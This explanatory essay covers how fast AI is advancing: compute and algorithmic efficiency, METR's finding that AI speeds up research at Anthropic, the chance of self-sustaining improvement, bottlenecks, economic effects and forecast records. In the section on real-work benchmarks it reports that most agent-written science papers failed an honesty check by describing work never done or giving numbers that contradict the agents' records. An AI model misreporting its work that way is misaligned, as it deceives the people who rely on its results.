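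No index of general ability goes back ten years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Joining them into a longer record requires models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks, but nobody tested the image classifiers of 2012 on newer benchmarks such as tests of university law.

The records that go back ten years or more each cover a single task, and they show different patterns. The annual fall in the ImageNet winner's error rose from 9 per cent in 2011 to 41 per cent in 2012, when AlexNet won, and stayed near that level for the next three years, averaging 38 per cent. It dropped to about 20 per cent a year after 2015, when there were few errors left to remove. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate for much longer. Stockfish gained up to 44 Elo points between January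 and September 2026, which is not far from the old average of 50 a year. The average error of three-day temperature forecasts only about halved between 1972 and 2017. Not every field where computers have improved has therefore seen growth as rapid as that since 2024, and it is unknown how that growth compares in size with the breakthrough of 2012, because no common scale covers both.

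## What drives the pace?

AI developers train their models with more computing power each year, and they also keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of computing power. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to progress. A further influence since 2025 is that AI models do part of the research that improves them.

### More chips and more money

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about tenfold every 18 months. Nine economists, some of them at METR, cite this Epoch AI estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which collects what outsiders know about the inputs to AI progress. Data on individual models have been scarce since 2024 because companies keep this information secret.

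Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth. By Epoch AI's older estimates, the computing power a dollar buys rises by 30 to 40 per cent a year. Spending has grown faster. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The two trends together would increase computing power about 3.2-fold a year (2.4 × 1.35). Much of the remaining growth probably comes from chips that work with shorter, less exact numbers, though the estimates also cover different years and models.

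The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Companies divide it between training, experiments and serving customers. Staff numbers at the leading companies also grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

Some of the money comes from customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still fund most of the companies' spending. The growth in compute therefore depends both on what AI earns now and on what investors expect it to earn.

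### Data

Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on more than ten times as much text as Chinchilla was in 2022, a growth rate of roughly threefold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and there are almost no public figures on what companies spend on data.

The quality of training data matters as well as the quantity. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, through improved filtering of web text and heavy spending on post-training data, for example. Filtering looks like a one-off gain, because once the bad text is gone there is little left to remove. But developers can keep producing new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI may be able to write many of them. Most estimates of algorithmic progress count these gains from data as better algorithms, because they only compare a model's performance with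 the number of operations used to train it.

### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models also use more compute after training. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations for each token it writes. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16, a hundred times as many. Training compute figures don't include these operations, so part of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from more computation on each question.

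No company publishes how fast this use is growing. OpenAI gave a partial figure in July 2026, saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent.

### How the gains multiply

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that matches an older one's scores with a sixth of the operations is six times as efficient. *Effective compute* is the number of operations multiplied by the method's relative efficiency, which equals the number of operations the older method would have needed for the same result.

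Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later it uses 4 × 10^25 operations and a method that is six times as efficient. The old method would have needed 24 × 10^25 operations to match the new model, so effective compute has grown 24-fold. After a second year at the same rates, effective compute has grown 576-fold, with a factor of 16 from extra operations and 36 from efficiency.

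Ho and colleagues published the estimate of a sixfold gain in December 2025, in the study behind the ECI. They compared leading models' abilities with their training compute and, as Epoch AI explains, estimated how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The last column of the table gives efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute if training compute grows fourfold a year. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, so that equal multiples count equally.

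| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (2025) | 1.5-fold | 23% |
| Pretraining, the largest models (2025) | 2.5-fold | 40% |
| Pretraining (2024) | 3-fold | 44% |
| All stages of training (2025) | 3.5-fold | 47% |
| Benchmark scores (December 2025) | 6-fold | 56% |
| All stages of training (2026) | 10-fold | 62% |

The pretraining estimates are lower partly because they leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. The higher estimates depend on how much compute recent models used, which outsiders have mostly had to guess.

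The ECI allows a rough check of the 24-fold figure for yearly growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, which would mean that effective compute grew only tenfold a year. However, models with more training compute are usually also newer and use better methods, so the 15-point estimate probably includes some of the gain from efficiency. If so, effective compute has grown more than tenfold a year.

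### Gains that appear only at large scale

The multiplication assumes that a better method helps a small model as much as a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Untested innovations might add another factor of ten. Much of the missing gain came from the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage is modest at small scale but grows with the amount of compute.

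Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in a formula. Ability is compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of compute available. If both are 10, ability is 100. If researchers double efficiency to 20 and compute stays at 10, ability is still 100. If compute then doubles to 20 as well, ability rises to 400. Dividing the ability of 400 by the compute of 20 gives an efficiency of 20, twice the old figure. The usual calculation therefore attributes a doubling to the better method, even though the method would have added nothing without the extra compute.

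Real methods are less extreme, but the example shows why adding up the shares in the table can't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Efficiency might then improve more slowly too. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at that size.

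### Strong models from modest training runs

The strongest evidence that better algorithms drive the pace came from Anthropic in December 2026. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that recent gains in capabilities have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing the training used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

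Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from that level, they would have reached 1.3 × 10^27 operations by March 2026. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than a tenth of that amount, yet they were far more capable than GPT-4.

In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figures may not be typical.

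A count of operations in training also leaves out the experiments that led to the method. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for the final training of its models and about 90 per cent for experiments. At that ratio, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would have required 10^27 in total, including experiments. Better algorithms can therefore be the direct cause of most progress while companies still need huge amounts of compute to find them. Kaplan takes a similar view, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

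*AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that growth in compute was about to slow and that progress would have to depend more on algorithms. OpenAI had found that the compute used to train record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser expected costs, chip supply and engineering problems to end this. Growth did slow. Five years at the earlier rate would have multiplied training compute by about 200,000, while five years at 4.5-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 1,800. But compute still grew very fast, and AI progress sped up in 2024 despite the slower growth.

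### AI as a research assistant

To improve a training method, researchers think of a change, code it, test it on a fairly small model and use the result to decide what to try next. AI models can help with all of these steps, and so far they have helped most with the coding. If this help lets a company find better methods sooner, its next model will be more capable for the same training compute, and can then help more with the next round of research. People often call this feedback loop *recursive self-improvement*, although METR (2026) warns that they use the term in several senses.

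Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives

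output per researcher = 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as much.

The result hardly changes if other work can replace coding more easily, or less easily, than the formula assumes. But research needs experiments too, and AI does not supply the compute for them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With 2.8 times the labour and the same compute, research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

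The starting figure of eight may also be too high. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, by Kwa's estimate. Dividing eight by 1.8 and repeating the calculation implies that researchers produce 2.1 times as much and research goes 1.5 times as fast. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a tool that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa still thinks that Anthropic's researchers probably produce more than twice as much as before, partly because AI also helps with other work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

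### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from METR worked there from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

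METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

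When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make those companies a poor comparison.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 14 points, it adds about 11 points a year and everything else adds about 3. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

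Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen it could disagree.

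### Is AI behind the speed-up?

The strongest case that AI is speeding up AI research is Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

The example of 24-fold growth in effective compute shows why. Doubling that pace means 576-fold growth in a year. If training compute still supplies a factor of 4, efficiency has to supply 144 instead of 6, so it must improve 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for this speedup. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy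 ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research considerably faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less certain in an unpublished version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

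Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the best case for a smaller effect from AI. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if that compute doubles too. Tadepalli calculates that this would bring AI's share of the speed-up below half. METR's confident statement about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments also use compute.

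However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that only the growth of labour has sped up. Figures on how companies divide their compute would help settle the matter. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to make these figures public, along with two other measures.

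The shape of the speed-up is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but the unreleased models in METR's graph are hard to reconcile with a single jump. dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. Part of the jump may reflect size, since Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus.

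The evidence for some speed-up at Anthropic is good, and AI has probably contributed to it. The estimate that researchers work ten times as fast is much weaker. It builds on the uncertain factor of two, and each step in the calculation multiplies the error. It is also well above Kwa's 2.8, although Kwa used figures from a few months earlier and counted only help with code. Self-reports are a poor way to decide between the two estimates. In a METR trial in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

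### Could the loop keep itself going?

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate forever. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding staff and compute. They calculate how much one extra ECI point would speed up AI research, and how much the faster research would then add to ECI.

If an AI model that is one point better makes research 9 per cent more productive, the effect is like adding 9 per cent more research effort. In the economists' model, that eventually makes algorithms about 9 per cent more efficient, which adds 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6 of a point, to the next AI model. That gain leads to another 0.35 of a point, then 0.2, and the effect dies away. If each point made research about 15 per cent more productive, each point would lead to another full point. Above 15 per cent, the gains would grow with every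 round.

The 9 per cent figure is based on reports from Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 ECI points apart, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

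Observers could easily misjudge the point at which AI self-improvement becomes self-amplifying. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a loop can pass that point before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid even if the loop hasn't passed it. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never sustained itself.

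### What could slow it down

Compute for experiments is the limit researchers discuss most. If twice as many ideas share the same chips, each gets half as much testing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggested that labour can replace compute easily, but the other, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, suggested that it hardly can. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the most severe form of this limit, because research at Anthropic has already sped up a great deal. The limit could still take effect later.

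Work that AI does not speed up also limits the pace. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half spent on coding and half on deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours. If it makes the coding a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 50.5 hours. Faster coding alone can never more than double the project's speed, because deciding what to try still takes 50 hours. But AI may also come to help with those decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

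Ideas may also get harder to find. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, leaving people the higher branches. A better robot reaches higher, so progress can come in bursts. Some areas also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

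Reinforcement learning may also have provided a burst of progress. A company that uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning can raise the latter to 99 while only roughly doubling its total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute, unless pretraining shrinks. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to September 2026.

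Training compute may become harder to expand. Cunningham and colleagues mention limits on power and capital, and local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If many efficiency gains appear only in larger models, these constraints would also slow algorithmic progress.

METR considered most of these limits in its July note on the economics of self-improvement and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Lorica reports that METR later assessed Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence for that conclusion is.

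## Does fast progress on tests show up in the world?

A test needs answers that someone can mark, and most work has none. There is no answer key for which product a company should drop or why a pupil has stopped trying. Test questions also tend to include all the information a model needs, whereas people in jobs rely on years of knowledge about their colleagues and customers. Developers can train models on any task a computer can check, so scores on tests of those tasks could all approach 100 per cent while AI remained unable to do most jobs.

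In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. They have begun to test whether AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the first agents' papers.

### The "normal technology" argument

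Even AI that could do the work might take a long time to change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the habit of treating AI as a kind of separate species.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) compares AI with electricity. Scientists first worked out the principles, then engineers built products, and then people had to learn to use them. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged their machines and their work, which took decades. On this view, benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, while the later stages determine how quickly AI's effects show up in the world.

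In their latest statement of the argument, from November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, since people can also ask whether trials could be faster.

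The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make arguments about bottlenecks irrelevant. Narayanan partly agrees, saying the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

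METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports the first half of the reply. But Lorica points out that much of that evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. The second half is harder to support. A much better model might design a better drug trial, but doctors would still have to wait to see how patients did.

### A trial with experienced programmers

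AI should help most with programming, and METR tested its effect on real work in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. The jobs took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmers could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

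The researchers measured the effect as

change = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1.

The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, so a job that took 100 minutes without it would take 119 minutes with it. Almost everyone had expected AI to save time, and the programmers still believed afterwards that it had helped.

| | Time with AI for a 100-minute job |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
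| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

An earlier trial found that AI made programmers 56 per cent faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. The training data for language models probably included many such servers. The difference between the two trials' results fits the objection to tests, although the trials also involved different people and AI tools.

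The slowdown was measured in a small trial, and its confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that AI might still help other programmers, and that later models might help the ones in the trial. A programmer who knows a million-line project very well has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does.

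### Why the second trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original programmers took 18 per cent less time on jobs with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new programmers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

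METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back some jobs. One programmer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs. Nine take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no time saved.

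METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR gave some participants Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and others Claude Fable 5, released in June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain for models released four months apart. But the design can't show how much either model helps compared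 with no AI. The pilot also measured a program's speed, which is the kind of result a computer can check.

### Benchmarks of real work

Several benchmarks from 2026 use tasks closer to what people do at work. *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one from the University of California, Berkeley. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, which has 100 everyday tasks. An agent receives a short request and has to find what it needs among emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets.

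Research is harder to grade. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked scientists at American national laboratories for unpublished ideas for follow-ups to existing papers, and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote 15 papers each. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on its own research work.

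| Work | Date (2026) | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, everyday tasks | November | About 60% |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | November | 46% |
| Berkeley's job tasks | July | About 25% |
| Follow-up papers in science | October | 0 of 135 |

These scores are far below the 94 per cent that the best model had reached on FrontierMath by September. Part of the gap comes from strict marking, where an agent fails a task if it misses any requirement. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 95 per cent of the time, it will meet all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10).

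Strict marking doesn't explain the result for science, though. Of the 135 papers, 114 also failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Relying on such a paper would be worse than having no paper.

OpenAI's figure is the most useful for judging time horizons. If agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours, their time horizon for that work is roughly three hours. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, more than ten times as long. The two figures may involve different models, and a company's own tasks may not be typical either. Within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs its models.

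### More code, but not as much more software

Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks are already visible inside software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million pieces of work, including code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just started using it with changes at firms that had not.

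According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools let developers write much more code, but their firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, the holdup was in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

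Firms may reorganise how they review code, or AI may do more of the reviewing. Until then, much of the gain in writing code will be lost because the code will wait longer for human reviewers.

### Fast revenue and small economic effects

The most visible effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building and equipping data centres, on which companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of US output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By that estimate, data centres alone had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026.

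Imports explain most of the difference. Furman calculates that the spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of output, but about three-quarters of that bought foreign equipment, which adds to output abroad. Rising share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total effect to about 0.6 per cent.

That estimate leaves out any gain in productivity, the amount people produce per hour. Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, believes there is a small gain but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds that the effect appears small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

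Revenue has grown much faster. Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. The effect on the economy can still be small because the economy is so large. Furman's figures imply total US output of about $34 trillion, so even if every customer were American, the two companies' revenue would equal only about $3 for every $1,000 of output. Also, not all revenue is extra output. If a firm spends $1 million on AI and cancels $1 million of other software, the AI company's revenue rises without adding to total output.

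Most firms also use AI little or not at all. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI at 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a third, total working time would fall by less than 2 per cent, and bottlenecks such as code review would reduce that saving.

Some firms even lose productivity at first. In the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little so far, most have not adopted it on any scale, and perhaps a tenth have gained a lot. If, of 100 equal firms, 10 gain 15 per cent, 20 lose 5 per cent and 70 stay the same, average productivity rises by only 0.5 per cent, although the 30 firms whose productivity changed are all paying for AI.

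Economists call this pattern of an early loss and a later gain a J-curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the United States has already reached the rising part of the curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. But the economist Ilian Mihov told the Chinese reporter that there was no AI miracle in the figures and that productivity growth had slowed in 2026. The J-curve is a plausible explanation for a slow start, but a technology that never paid off would start slowly too, so only a later rise could confirm it. Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, well short of the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

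### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little of AI. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred.

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
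| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 4% of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
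| No large effect on output or jobs by now | Most forecasters | No large effect |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years before that estimate, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

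The last row of the table shows that the same forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were right that the economy would hardly change, as you would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The misses are also less independent than they look, because one mistake about the trend could make many forecasts wrong at once. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed a rate between the old one and the new one.

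Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress slightly sooner than it came. Todd says that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was also a little too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75 per cent in July. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It gave a figure of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

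### Earlier overconfidence

For most of AI's history, its experts made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an online catalogue, quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. A catalogue of failures can't show how often experts were wrong, but these were leading researchers making predictions in their own field.

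Funders have lost patience with AI twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI researchers had not delivered what they promised, and both Britain and the United States cut their spending on the field. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems collapsed, partly because hand-written rules were expensive to maintain.

Unlike Simon, forecasters today have years of measurements to extrapolate from and a record of how earlier forecasts did. He had a few promising programs and little reason to think that methods that worked on small problems would work on large ones. AI companies now also have paying customers, whereas research in the 1960s depended mostly on government grants.

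Another funding collapse is possible, because investors pay for most of the companies' spending. In Furman's model, an end to both the data centre boom and the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year, well short of a recession. The effect on AI could be larger, since training and experiments depend on the companies' spending.

The forecasts behind the better record since 2025 were also about easier questions than Simon's. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored were about a test result or a company's revenue one or two years ahead. Simon's was about all human work, for which nobody yet has a trend to extrapolate.
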